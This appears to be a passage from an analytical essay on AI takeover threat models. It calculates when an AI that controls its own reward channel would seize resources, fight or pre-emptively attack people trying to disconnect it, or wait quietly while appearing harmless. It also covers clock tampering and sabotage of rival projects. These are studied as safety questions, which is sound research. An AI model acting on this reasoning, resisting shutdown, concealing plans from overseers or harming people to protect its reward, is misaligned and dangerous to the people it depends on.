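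If the discount rate and the floor are both zero, neither curve gives diminishing returns in expected duration. With *h* = *a*/*R*, the expected duration is *R*/*a*, so each unit adds the same 100 years. With exponentially falling hazard, each unit multiplies the duration by ten. Bostrom's conclusion that a wireheaded AI would expand without limit fits this case well. Once there is a floor, the expected duration cannot exceed 1/*f*, which is 100,000 years in the example. An undiscounting AI on the 1/*R* curve would reach half that limit with 1,000 units, and could still nearly double its expected duration by acquiring more. A discounting AI with 1,000 units could raise its expected utility by only about 0.1%.

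How the hazard changes with resources *R* depends on the danger. The hazard of power failure falls almost exponentially as spare supplies are added, while the hazard from undiscovered software faults may fall more like 1/*R*. The hazard from people who want to switch the AI off follows neither formula, because they can see its defences growing and respond. Their efforts might make the hazard rise with *R* over some range.

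### The gain from checking

An AI can also use resources to find out what its hazard is, though it learns something about this without using any, simply by going without a loss. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) considers an agent that believes its hazard rate is constant but does not know the value. The agent's belief is a gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive quantities, with parameters α₀ and β₀. After *t* years without a loss, the second parameter has grown to β₀ + *t*, and the expected hazard is α₀/(β₀ + *t*). If the AI starts with α₀ = 1 and β₀ = 100 years, it expects a hazard of 1% a year at first, 0.5% after a century without a loss, and 0.1% after nine centuries. The estimate falls because the AI has gained evidence that its reward channel was fairly safe all along, not because the channel has become safer.

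Not knowing the hazard also makes the future worth more at the outset. For the same belief about the hazard, Fedus and colleagues reproduce Sozou's 1998 result that the chance of surviving to time *t* is 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* is the expected hazard at the start. If *k* is 1%, the AI has a 50% chance of lasting a century, against 37% if it knew the hazard to be exactly 1%. With a discount rate of 1%, its *V* is 59.6 reward-years instead of 50. Low hazards add more to *V* than equally likely high ones take away, because *V* cannot fall below zero but can become very large as *h* shrinks. This reasoning assumes a steady hazard, and an uneventful century would be poor evidence about an opponent who was waiting for a good moment.

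Deliberate tests can do more than waiting. The standard measure of a test's value, given in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is the expected value of acting optimally with the information minus the expected value of acting optimally without it. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody kept a hidden switch that can cut its reward. The hazard is 10% a year if the switch exists and 1 in 10,000 a year if it doesn't, and the discount rate is 1%. The AI could remove any switch by rebuilding its channel, but it would lose 6 reward-years while the work interrupted its reward.

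- If it does nothing, its expected value is 0.95 × 99.01 + 0.05 × 9.09 = 94.51.
- If it rebuilds without checking, its expected value is 99.01 − 6 = 93.01.
- If it checks first, with a perfect test, and rebuilds only if it finds a switch, its expected value is 0.95 × 99.01 + 0.05 × 93.01 = 98.71.

The check is therefore worth 4.2 reward-years, minus any reward lost in carrying it out. Its value comes from letting the AI skip rebuilding in the 95% of cases where rebuilding is unnecessary. If rebuilding lost no reward, the AI would rebuild without checking, and the check would be worth nothing.

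Repeated checks lose value quickly. If the test misses one switch in ten and never gives a false alarm, the first check is worth about 3.8 reward-years. After a clean result, the chance that there is a switch falls to about 0.5%, and a second check is worth 0.4. A third is worth 0.04. This pattern resembles the exponential hazard curve, and it holds only if the checks have independent errors, just as the copies had to fail independently. If one switch in a hundred is undetectable by any test of this design, repeating the test cannot lower the chance that there is a switch below about one in 2,000, and further checks of the same sort become worthless.

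Observation cannot reduce some doubts. For example, an AI unsure whether its goal was the reward message or what the message stood for, an ambiguity Cohen and colleagues describe, could not settle the question by building better instruments.

An experiment in *AIXIjs* shows an agent running out of things to learn. The agent seeks knowledge instead of reward, and values an action by how much it expects the action to change its beliefs. Its world is a grid of 100 squares with a reward dispenser on one of them. In one version, the agent was uncertain only about the dispenser's location. Once it found the dispenser, no action could teach it anything, so every action had a value of zero. Because the agent broke ties at random, it then wandered, and it explored 77% of the grid on average. In another version, the agent held separate beliefs about each square, so it was still uncertain about the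 rest after finding the dispenser, and it explored 99%. These agents were not trying to secure a reward, but they show that whether an agent ever finishes checking depends on which possibilities it can represent.

### The resource theorem at the ceiling

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, try to prove that agents with almost any goal will take resources. They divide a universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent allocates its resources among the regions and picks an action in each one. More resources make more actions available, and some actions yield new resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states, and it picks a strategy that maximizes this sum. The agent may be indifferent to a region, such as the one where people live, in which case that region has the same utility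 whatever state it ends up in.

Two of their theorems cover this indifferent case. Their term "cheap lunch" means a course of action in a region that returns all the resources it uses and brings in some new ones, such as building solar panels. By Theorem 1, if an agent has a best strategy and could add a cheap lunch using only resources that strategy leaves free, then at least one best strategy takes resources from the indifferent region. Theorem 2 has the stronger conclusion that every best strategy takes them, but it also requires that the region's resources let the agent reach a strictly higher utility elsewhere than it could without them.

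An AI that is certain of keeping its maximal reward already has the highest possible utility, so no resources could increase it. The extra condition therefore fails, and Theorem 2 does not apply. Theorem 1 may still apply, but its conclusion is weak. If leaving the people's region alone is also a best strategy, the AI is indifferent between that and stripping the region, and what happens depends on how it breaks ties. One tie-breaking rule is the random wandering in *AIXIjs*, and an AI that used it could take the resources by accident.

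Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy universe of bits. An agent can burn a bit in one region to get a unit of energy, and use it to turn a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. They show that if those regions start with enough 0s, every best strategy burns all the bits in the region the agent is indifferent to, or all but one. If every bit in the regions it cares about is already a 1, the agent has no use for energy, and burning nothing is one of its best strategies.

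This toy universe is deterministic, and the agent's utility depends only on the final state. The condition in Theorem 2 has a natural counterpart for an AI whose reward might be lost, with *V* = 1/(ρ + *h*) in place of the utility of a final state. The condition then holds whenever extra resources make *h* even slightly smaller. They always do on both hazard curves, since *e*^(−*kR*) and *a*/*R* keep falling without reaching zero. The condition would fail only if the hazard reached its floor, or if the AI could not tell so small a difference from none. So an AI that is nearly sure of its reward satisfies the condition, but an AI with perfect certainty does not.

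The size of the improvement still matters under Theorem 3, which covers an agent that cares about the region it would strip, but only up to some small amount. The agent is bound to take the resources only if they raise its utility elsewhere by more than that amount. In the backup example with a 1% discount rate, going from three copies to an unlimited number raises *V* by about 0.01 reward-years, or less than four days at the maximum. The theorem would therefore not guarantee expansion by an AI whose preference for leaving people alone was worth more than four days of reward. An AI that didn't discount would gain about 9,000 reward-years from the same change, so its preference would have to be far stronger for the guarantee to fail.

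Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider it implausible that a powerful agent would find the Earth's resources not worth taking. They cite about 10⁷ joules of sunlight per square metre per day and another 10⁸ joules of chemical energy stored in each square metre's living matter. These are large amounts for an agent that can always use more energy. But a reward channel that drew 1 kilowatt would use only about 8.6 × 10⁷ joules a day, which is the sunlight on roughly nine square metres, or about 45 with solar panels that capture a fifth of it. Energy beyond that would be useful to the agent only if it lowered the hazard.

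The proofs also rely on the assumption that resources are "never detrimental", because they only give the agent more freedom of action. This is true within the model, where regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, so stripping one region can't provoke anybody in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the independence of regions is not entirely realistic, and that their model can handle other agents only if the first agent can somehow predict the results of its actions when others are present. For an AI with a reward to lose, provoking people could raise *h* before the new resources began to lower it.

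## What acquiring and fighting for resources puts at risk

If an AI already receiving maximum reward tries to get more resources, it can provoke people, damage equipment or make mistakes, any of which could end the reward the resources were meant to protect.

In an essay on when an AI would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI would try to seize power only if it preferred its best plan for doing so to its best alternative. That depends on how good the alternative is, how much the AI values what success would bring, and how much it dislikes failing and the steps along the way. He thinks people often overlook this comparison when they conclude that an AI would try to seize power because power is useful for almost any goal. He gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but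 would then have to leave her country and live under a false identity, and she might already be content with her job.

An AI at its reward ceiling would do almost as well by leaving resources alone as by trying to gain them and succeeding. If it cares only about reward, it has no scruples about lying or stealing, so it dislikes the steps involved only if they interrupt its reward. Its decision depends mostly on how likely it is to fail and how much reward it would then lose.

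### Ways to lose the reward

The most obvious danger is retaliation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that when a human is in the reward loop, an agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get reward. An AI that has taken over its reward channel no longer needs anyone's approval, but it may still depend on people for electricity, cooling and spare parts. If it harms some of them, the others have a reason to cut its power.

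Exposure can be just as harmful to the AI. It may face a low risk of losing its reward only because nobody has noticed that it controls that reward. Buying a data centre or stealing computer time leaves records that investigators could trace back to the AI, so it could gain the resources and still lose the reward. *Reward button alignment*, an online post about an AI that works for presses of a button, relies on lawyers and accountants for this kind of discovery, and on an extra year in which the police or a public outcry might bring subtle problems to light.

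A fight could also destroy the channel by accident. Even if the opponents don't know where it is, a damaged power grid, a fire or a severed cable could interrupt the signal. If the AI attacks the people around it, the fighting will usually be near its own hardware.

Moving the channel somewhere safer carries a different risk, because the signal must at some point run on equipment that has never carried it. A mistake could leave the signal at 0, or send the reward to a machine that the AI does not count as itself. If the AI also rewrites its own code, the new version might value something else and neglect the reward. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that AIs may not want to improve themselves, which would make self-improvement less likely than most models assume. Omohundro expected AIs to want to improve themselves, but an AI whose reward is already at its maximum has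 little to gain from an improvement and much to lose from a botched change. It could keep the old channel running until the new one had proved reliable, but it could not easily test a change to its own goals this way.

Each new site is another place to defend. Suppose each backup copy independently has a 1% chance of breaking down in a given year and a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting in an intruder who can change the signal. The AI loses its reward if all the copies break down in the same year or if an intruder gets into any one of them. Its yearly chance of losing the reward is about 101 in 10,000 with one copy, 3 in 10,000 with two, slightly more than that with three, and 4 in 10,000 with four. The AI is therefore safest with two copies and would turn down a third even if it were free.

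Finally, an AI that expands beyond what it can supervise needs helpers, such as copies of itself, simpler programs or hired people. If a plan needs 100 helpers and each has a 99.9% chance of doing its part, the plan has only about a 90% chance of working. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses making the reward function an agent that looks for cases where a system claims a high reward but a human would disagree. The checking agent would have to be more powerful, in a subtle sense, than the agent it checks. For a reward-seeking AI that appointed a guard, the guard's power would be a risk, because a guard strong enough to keep people out of the reward channel might also be strong enough to take it.

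### The break-even risk

The break-even risk is the highest chance of losing everything at which an attempt to gain resources is still worth making. Suppose that an AI faces a yearly hazard *h*₀, and that a successful attempt would lower it to *h*₁. The attempt fails with probability *q*, and failure ends the reward for good. An AI that stays put has the value 1/(ρ + *h*₀), where ρ is its discount rate. If it makes the attempt, its expected value is

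(1 − *q*) × 1/(ρ + *h*₁).

The attempt is worth making if this is larger than 1/(ρ + *h*₀). Rearranging gives

*q* < (*h*₀ − *h*₁)/(ρ + *h*₀).

Suppose *h*₀ is 1 in 10,000 and *h*₁ is 1 in a million. The limit depends heavily on the AI's patience.

| Discount rate per year | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 49.5% |
| 0.1% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 0.98% |
| 10% | 0.099% |

An AI that does not discount future reward would value a 1% chance of a million years of reward as much as the 10,000 years it expects if it stays put, so it would accept almost any better odds. With a discount rate of 1%, success would add only about one reward-year to the 99 it already expects, so it should not accept more than about a 1% chance of losing everything.

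Even perfect safety would not be worth a risk above *h*₀/(ρ + *h*₀). If we treat ρ as a yearly chance that the future stops mattering to the AI, this limit is the probability that the AI loses its reward before that happens. On this reckoning, an AI should not run a greater risk today than it would otherwise run over its entire future.

The acceptable risk is much smaller when the AI will receive its reward only once. Suppose an attempt could raise the probability of getting the reward from 0.999 to 0.9999. If *q* is the probability that the attempt fails, it is worth making when (1 − *q*) × 0.9999 is more than 0.999. The limit on *q* is therefore about 0.09%, even though success would remove 90% of the danger. In the repeated case, removing 99% of the danger justified a 99% risk for the undiscounting AI, because it faced the same danger again every year. The argument that an AI must expand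 to remove its last doubts and the argument that it should never risk so much for so little can therefore both be right, but about different agents.

The limit applies to the combined risk from all routes to failure. If retaliation, exposure, damage, rebuilding errors, intruders and unreliable helpers each had a 0.2% chance of ending the reward, the total risk would be about 1.2%. The AI with a 1% discount rate could accept any one of these risks alone, but not all six together. If the only risk came from helpers who each had a 99.9% chance of doing their part, it could rely on at most nine of them.

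Some failures cost less than the whole reward. In Carlsmith's example, the employee might fail to break into the payment system without anyone catching her. Suppose that a failed attempt leaves the AI in control but raises its hazard to *h*₂. Writing *V*₀, *V*₁ and *V*₂ for the values at the three hazards, the condition becomes

*q* < (*V*₁ − *V*₀)/(*V*₁ − *V*₂).

With a discount rate of 1% and an *h*₂ of 1% a year, *V*₂ is about 50 reward-years and the limit on *q* doubles to about 2%. If failure raises the hazard to 10% a year, the limit is 1.1%, barely higher than if failure ended the reward immediately.

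Even an attempt that is sure to succeed can lose the AI more reward than it gains. If the same AI has to switch off its reward signal while it moves the channel, the lower hazard would make up for an interruption of just under a year, but no longer.

Since so much depends on ρ, it matters how far ahead trained systems would plan. Carlsmith sees no strong argument that an AI with an unbounded time horizon would be commercially useful, and many tasks people want done seem to him too short to encourage large grabs for power. But he thinks an AI could acquire an unbounded horizon its designers didn't intend, for example by taking "harmlessness" to include preventing harm in the distant future.

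### Growing one unit at a time

The break-even risk fits a single gamble, such as an attempted coup. Most growth is gradual, and an AI could stop at any point. Let *R* be the resources that the AI holds, and suppose that each additional unit carries a small chance *c* of losing everything while the AI acquires it. For a small addition, the gain in value as a fraction of the present value is −*h*′(*R*)/(ρ + *h*), where *h*′(*R*) is the rate at which the hazard changes as resources increase. The minus sign makes the gain positive when the hazard is falling. The AI should keep growing while this fraction is larger than *c*, and stop when

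−*h*′(*R*)/(ρ + *h*) = *c*.

The rule assumes that the AI grows quickly, so that it loses little reward to the old hazard along the way.

Take the two curves from the previous section, on which the hazard above its floor *f* either falls exponentially, as *a*·e^(−*kR*), or falls in proportion to 1/*R*, as *a*/*R*. For illustration, let *a* be 0.001 and *k* be 1. On the exponential curve, the rule gives a stopping point of

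*R* = (1/*k*) ln[*a*(*k* − *c*)/(*c*(ρ + *f*))].

On the *a*/*R* curve, the stopping point is the positive solution of (ρ + *f*)*R*² + *aR* = *a*/*c*.

| ρ + *f* | Risk per unit, *c* | Stop, exponential curve | Stop, *a*/*R* curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 13 units | 500 units |
| 2 in a million | 1 in a million | 20 units | 22,000 units |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 5 units | 10 units |
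| 1% | 1 in a million | 12 units | 316 units |

On the exponential curve, making growth a thousand times safer adds only about seven units, because the stopping point depends on the logarithm of *c*. On the *a*/*R* curve, the stopping point grows roughly with the square root of 1/*c* once *c* is small, so the patient AI in the first two rows goes from 500 units to about 22,000. If the dangers to the AI's reward resemble a long search for hidden flaws, anything that makes expansion safer will greatly increase how many resources it takes.

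A small risk per unit can add up to a large one, even if each purchase looks cautious on its own. By the time the patient AI stops at 500 units, it has accepted about a 39% chance of losing everything, because its expected duration rises from about 1,000 years with one unit to 250,000 years with 500.

In practice, the risk will vary from unit to unit. It is safe to acquire spare storage that nobody else wants, but not a power station in use. Suppose the patient AI on the *a*/*R* curve can take 1,000 unclaimed units at a risk of 1 in a million each, and every further unit belongs to somebody. Once it has taken the unclaimed units, it will accept a risk of up to about 1 in 3,000 for one more, so it will stop there if taking a unit from its owner is riskier than that.

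Resources can also add a danger that lasts as long as the AI holds them. If each unit adds a yearly hazard *b*, perhaps because it needs guarding, the total yearly hazard on the slower curve becomes *f* + *a*/*R* + *bR*, which is lowest at *R* = √(*a*/*b*). If *b* is one in a billion, that minimum is at 1,000 units, and any growth beyond it makes the AI less safe even if acquiring the units involves no risk.

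### Strong rivals, defeated rivals and rivals who attack

An AI with strong rivals should usually leave them alone. Suppose a fight has a 90% chance of failing, and *h*₀ and *h*₁ are as before. The AI with a 1% discount rate would fight only if the chance of failure were below 0.98%, so it stays out. If it counts only the next 1,000 years and doesn't discount within them, its limit rises to about 4.8%, and it still stays out. An AI without any discounting or end date would fight, since its limit is 99%. Strong rivals would deter that AI only if they made victory almost impossible.

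Quiet growth is more attractive in this situation, unless it alarms the rivals so much that *h* rises with *R*. In that case, the left side of the stopping rule is negative, and the AI should not take even one more unit. It might still have a reason to jump at once to a much larger *R*, past the range in which it looks threatening but cannot defend itself. The break-even risk applies to that jump because it is a single gamble.

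Once the AI has defeated its rivals, its calculation looks much more like Bostrom's, because people can no longer retaliate or discover anything and the risk per unit falls to the chance of accidents. On the *a*/*R* curve, the patient AI would go on to 22,000 units if each carried a risk of 1 in a million. It would go further if the risk were smaller, and would never stop if the risk were zero. Even without a fight, the expansion would use up whatever the defeated people needed to live. An AI that depended on them to run its power stations would first have to replace them, and its own hazard could be higher until it did.

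Carlsmith thinks the traditional argument for AI takeover is persuasive largely because of a related case, in which the AI still has rivals but could defeat them very easily. Failure is then so unlikely that the AI hardly needs to consider it, and it has so many ways to win that it can avoid any step it dislikes. To have a reason to take over, it only needs to see some value in having done so. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI could end up in this position, especially if progress is fast, but he thinks people should try to prevent this and may well be able to.

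Suppose a takeover would fail only once in 10,000 attempts and the AI discounts future reward at 1% a year. By the formula, it would attack if sharing the world with people added more than about one in a million to its yearly hazard. Being almost completely satisfied with its reward would not stop an AI from attacking people it could beat at almost no risk.

Staying put is worth less to the AI if rivals will attack it anyway. Suppose people are trying to shut it down with a 10% chance of success each year, so *h*₀ is 10%, and winning a fight against them would reduce the hazard to 1 in 10,000. Even with a discount rate of 1%, the AI should fight unless its chance of failure is above about 91%. An AI that discounts at 10% a year would accept a chance of failure of about 50%, compared with about 1 in 1,000 in the peaceful example. An attack also gives the AI more reason to acquire resources.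 On the *a*/*R* curve, if the attack raises *a* from 0.001 to 0.1, an AI with ρ + *f* at 1% and a risk of 1 in 1,000 per unit would stop at about 95 units instead of 10.

The expectation of an attack is enough to give the AI a reason to strike first. A 20% yearly chance of an attack that works half the time raises the hazard by the same 10 percentage points. People who expect the AI to strike first might try to shut it down sooner, and this mutual fear could start a fight that neither side would have chosen if the AI had thought its reward was safe. Human offers that make staying put safer could reduce the danger by lowering the risk the AI expects.

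### The value of waiting

An AI whose chance of failure is below the break-even risk may still do better to wait. It cannot try again after a failed attack, but if it waits, it can still attack next year and collect its reward in the meantime.

Suppose again that the AI discounts at 1% a year and could lower its hazard from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. An attempt now would have a 0.5% chance of failing, below the limit of 0.98%, and would be worth about 0.48 reward-years more than never acting. If the AI expects ten years of preparation to lower the chance of failure to 0.1%, it should wait. Waiting and then acting is worth 0.80 reward-years more than never acting, after allowing for discounting and the chance of losing the reward before it can act.

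In general, delaying an attempt leaves the AI exposed to the larger hazard for a while longer, but it also postpones the moment at which the AI risks everything. It should wait as long as its chance of failure is falling each year by more than

*h*₀ − *h*₁ − *q*(ρ + *h*₀).

This quantity cannot be larger than *h*₀ − *h*₁, the extra hazard the AI faces by staying in its present position for another year. In the example, it is less than 1 in 10,000 at any discount rate. So an AI that does not discount the future would postpone the attempt for years to improve its odds even slightly, although it would accept a 99% chance of failure if it had to choose now or never. Its patience makes an eventual takeover much more attractive, but also means that it loses little by waiting.

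Waiting is a poor choice when the AI's position is getting worse. If people are improving their monitoring or building other AIs that might compete with it, its chance of failure may rise each year, and an early attempt could be its best one. Waiting is also risky when the AI is under attack. Suppose it faces a yearly hazard of 10% that victory would cut to 1 in 10,000, has a 50% chance of failure, and discounts at 1% a year. It should then wait only if its chance of success is improving by more than about 4.5 percentage points a year.

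By waiting, an AI might also learn that it has little need to fight. The AI from the previous section that starts out expecting a hazard of 1% a year lowers its estimate as time passes without a loss. If it discounts at 1% a year, it would at first accept a risk of up to 40% to make its reward completely safe. After a century without a loss, it would accept at most 28%, and after nine centuries about 8%.

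An AI that has decided never to expand and an AI that is waiting for better odds would both sit quietly with their reward at the maximum, so people could easily mistake the second for the first. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward will not be inclined to stop, which could cause further difficulties with agents that operate over long periods. A waiting AI would keep its reward high for years before anyone learned what else it planned to do to protect it.

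### Does keeping a button pressed require conquest?

Commenters in an online discussion of AI risk debated almost exactly this calculation for an AI that has seized the button that delivers its reward. One side argued that such an AI has everything it wants and no reason to start trouble. If people were a danger, they said, it would be simpler and safer to leave on a spacecraft with the button. The AI could discard most of itself, take a large energy supply, and press the button in empty space, where nobody would have a reason to follow it. They also argued that a hostile takeover might be too risky to attempt if many weaker AIs were guarding resources.

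The other side answered that the AI would obviously have to eliminate any agent with more than a 0.00001% chance of taking the button away, and that controlling everything within reach would let it press the button for billions more years. When an opponent objected that the AI must compare the risk of hiding with the risk of attacking, the defender of conquest agreed but thought the answer was overwhelmingly obvious. The defender argued that fighting humans would carry essentially no risk for a superintelligence, while ignoring them would carry a large one, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another.

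The two sides used the same method but disagreed about the probabilities. For illustration, suppose staying put leaves a yearly hazard of 1 in 10,000. Leaving in a spacecraft fails 1% of the time and otherwise lowers the hazard to 1 in 100,000. Conquest fails 10% of the time and otherwise lowers it to 1 in a million. The table gives the value of each plan in reward-years.

| Discount rate per year | Stay put | Leave | Conquer |
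|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 99,000 | 900,000 |
| 0.1% | 909 | 980 | 899 |
| 1% | 99.01 | 98.90 | 89.99 |

Leaving is best for an AI with the middle discount rate, as its advocates argue. Staying is best for an AI that discounts more heavily, and conquest is best for one that doesn't discount at all. But if conquest failed only once in 10,000 attempts, as its advocates seemed to expect, it would be the best plan at all three discount rates.

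The threshold of 0.00001%, or one in 10 million, is harder to defend. If it is a yearly hazard that conquest would remove, an AI that discounts at 1% could accept only about a 1 in 100,000 risk of failure. An AI with no discounting could accept a large risk if people were the only danger it faced, but only about a 1% risk if other dangers added an unavoidable hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year. If the threshold is instead a single chance over the AI's whole future, an attack would be worthwhile only if its chance of failing were below about one in 10 million.

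Running a reward channel for billions of years would take less energy than it sounds. A channel that drew 1 kilowatt for a billion years would use about 3 × 10¹⁹ joules. People currently use roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so this is less than three weeks of their consumption. The defender of conquest pointed out that the useful life of the universe depends on how much usable energy is left, so more energy would always be useful. This is correct for an AI that values the trillionth year as much as the first. With a discount rate of even 0.1% a year, all the reward after the first 20,000 years is worth about two millionths of a reward-year, or roughly a minute at the maximum, and no ordinary risk would be worth taking for it.

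Another participant doubted that the AI would care about time at all. It might follow the reward signal from the button through the wires and into the chip, find the clock its software uses to add up reward, and alter it to get the equivalent of endless reward in an instant. It would then have no reason to prefer a billion years at the maximum to one second, and the hazard formula would no longer describe it, because a later loss could not reduce a total it had already counted. The participant also suggested that an AI altering its own reward circuitry might go so far that its hardware stopped working. A designer could not count on either outcome, since an AI that measured its reward in calendar time would gain nothing from a false clock.

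The strongest argument for conquest is the possibility of a second superintelligence. This raises the hazard of staying put and could also raise the hazard of leaving, since a rival that expanded through space might eventually reach the spacecraft. If a rival increased the yearly hazard after leaving from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, an AI that discounts at 0.1% would value leaving at only 495 reward-years, and conquest would be better even with its 10% chance of failure. Instead of defeating people, the AI could try to stop them from building a rival by sabotaging their projects or bargaining, but neither side of the discussion worked out how risky that would be.

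## Utility functions and decision rules that change the answer

The calculations so far describe an AI that chooses the plan with the highest total expected reward, however small the margin. Designers could give a reward-seeker a different utility function or decision rule, and some of these changes would make it stop gathering resources sooner. But a capable AI may rewrite its own code or build a successor, so it also matters whether the change would last.

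*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent foresees the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its present utility function. Such an agent would keep a cautious utility function, because a reckless successor would do badly by that function. It has less reason to keep its rule for choosing between plans, since its utility function may place no value on the rule. The conclusion also assumes that the agent maximises perfectly. According to *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), an agent that optimises imperfectly can lose its alignment exponentially by modifying itself, while an agent whose only flaw is inaccurate knowledge does not.

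### Bounded utility

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 99.9%, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

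"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" shows that every theory for ranking gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features. A reckless theory ranks a tiny chance of a large enough prize above any sure thing. A timid theory sometimes permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight extra risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

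An AI that doesn't discount future reward is reckless about years at the maximum, and would take all 50,000 swaps. The same disposition gave it a break-even risk of 99%. An AI that discounts at 1% a year is timid. Ten years at the maximum are worth 9.5 reward-years to it, a hundred are worth 63.2 and a thousand are worth 99.995, and no stretch of time can be worth more than 100. It accepts the first three swaps and refuses the fourth, which would add less than 0.005% to the value of the prize at a 0.1% risk of losing it.

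Beckstead and Thomas show that a theory that maximises expected value is timid exactly when it has an upper bound on value. Designers could therefore impose a bound without discounting, by making utility depend on the number of years *T* that the AI spends at the maximum. One choice is 1 − e^(−*T*/τ), where τ sets how quickly the utility levels off. This equals the discounted value of *T* years at a rate of 1/τ, divided by τ, so a bounded AI with τ at 100 years would rank every plan the same way as the one that discounts at 1%.

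Other bounded functions behave differently. Suppose utility is *T*/(*T* + *K*), so that *K* years at maximum reward give half of the highest possible utility. If *K* is 100, an AI that has already had 1,000 years ranks its options the same way as a new AI with a *K* of 1,100. It is therefore willing to take larger risks for a long future than it was at the start, even though its utility is much closer to the bound. Designers who tested it early would underestimate the risks it would take later. Beckstead and Thomas object more generally that timid theories make the value of a choice depend on distant or past events that the choice cannot affect.

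An agent close to its utility bound can gain almost no more utility but can lose almost all of it. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years already bring an agent extremely close to its bound, it prefers the first bet, giving up a 50% chance of 10⁷⁰ times as many happy years to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

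An AI this cautious may still have reason to act. The table uses invented numbers for an AI that wants only to maximise its chance of keeping its reward. The table's entries include the risk that the action itself ends the reward, which is 1 in 100,000 for adding a spare power supply and 1 in 100 for seizing the power grid.

| Plan | Nobody is interfering | People are trying to disconnect it |
|---|---|---|
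| Do nothing | 99.9% | 70% |
| Add a spare power supply | 99.99% | 80% |
| Seize the grid | 99.0% | 99.0% |

When nobody is interfering, the AI installs a spare power supply unless doing so carries a risk above about 0.09%, in which case it does nothing. If people are trying to disconnect it, the same aversion to loss gives it a reason to seize the power grid.

Caution can also apply to the probabilities instead of the utilities. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which Beckstead and Thomas also discuss, an agent passes its probabilities through a risk function *r* that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. If an AI can only keep its reward or lose it, with utilities 1 and 0, each plan is worth *r*(*P*), where *P* is the chance of keeping it. Since *r* increases with *P*, the AI chooses the plan with the highest *P*, as it would under expected utility, however risk-averse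 it is.

The risk function does matter when it is uncertain how long the AI will keep its reward. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and a constant hazard, the value 1/(ρ + *h*) becomes 1/(ρ + 2*h*), as if the hazard had doubled. In the earlier example, where success would cut the hazard from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in a million, the break-even risk falls from 99% to 90% for an AI that does not discount, and from 0.980% to 0.975% for one that discounts at 1%. Beckstead and Thomas find more generally that risk-weighting does not prevent recklessness unless utility is also bounded.

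A bounded utility function can even make an AI pay more attention to unlikely dangers. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a Utopia with a well-documented happy history, where an unlikely conspiracy theory holds that earlier generations hid a terrible past. If the records are right, the world is already about as good as it can be, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost no value. If the conspiracy theory is right, helping a few people adds much more. A bounded agent may therefore prefer helping a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true to helping everyone alive if the records are right. An AI at its reward ceiling is in a similar position. It has nothing to gain in the likely world, where its reward is safe, so all its expected gains come from unlikely worlds where a hidden switch or a secret enemy threatens that reward, and Bostrom's argument from lingering doubt applies in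 full.

A bounded utility function should survive a redesign better than most safeguards, because it is part of what the AI uses to judge a successor. An unbounded successor would accept long-shot gambles that the bounded AI rates as bad. But the AI would be preserving an aversion to losing its reward, which is useful to people only while they don't threaten that reward.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

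If unlikely dangers drive the expansion, designers might try to make the AI ignore them. Smith and Monton have recently argued that an agent may treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Monton named this view Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a letter of 1714. An AI that followed it would stop adding backups once the remaining probability of danger was below the threshold.

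If an AI ignores small probabilities, its choices depend on how it divides up its dangers. Suppose it ignores any probability below 1 in 100,000 and faces a hazard of 1 in a million a year. It would ignore the hazard every year and have a 63% chance of losing its reward within a million years. A thousand separate dangers of that size would add up to 0.1% a year, but it would ignore them all if it considered them one at a time. If it reconsidered its position every second, it would even ignore a danger of 1% a year, which is about 3 in 10 billion per decision. Beckstead and Thomas raise the same difficulty about outcomes. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold, and it is unclear whether they count as one outcome or many.

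The AI would also ignore the dangers of its own actions. A plan to seize resources might have 5,000 steps, each with a 1 in a million chance of ending the reward. The whole plan would then have about a 0.5% chance of ending it, roughly five times the break-even risk in the peaceful example for an AI that discounts at 10% a year. An AI that checked each step separately would treat the risk as zero and go ahead.

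Beckstead and Thomas offer, but do not endorse, a repaired version they call tail discounting. The agent ranks all outcomes from worst to best, sets aside a small slice at each end rather than dropping individual outcomes, and compares plans by their expected value over the rest. It consults the extreme slices only to break ties. This solves the adding-up problem if the AI applies it to its whole future. For an AI that counts only the next 1,000 years and sets aside the worst 1 in 10,000, a hazard of 1 in a million a year adds up to a 0.1% chance of loss, which is too large to ignore. The AI would want to bring the hazard below about 1 in 10 million a year.

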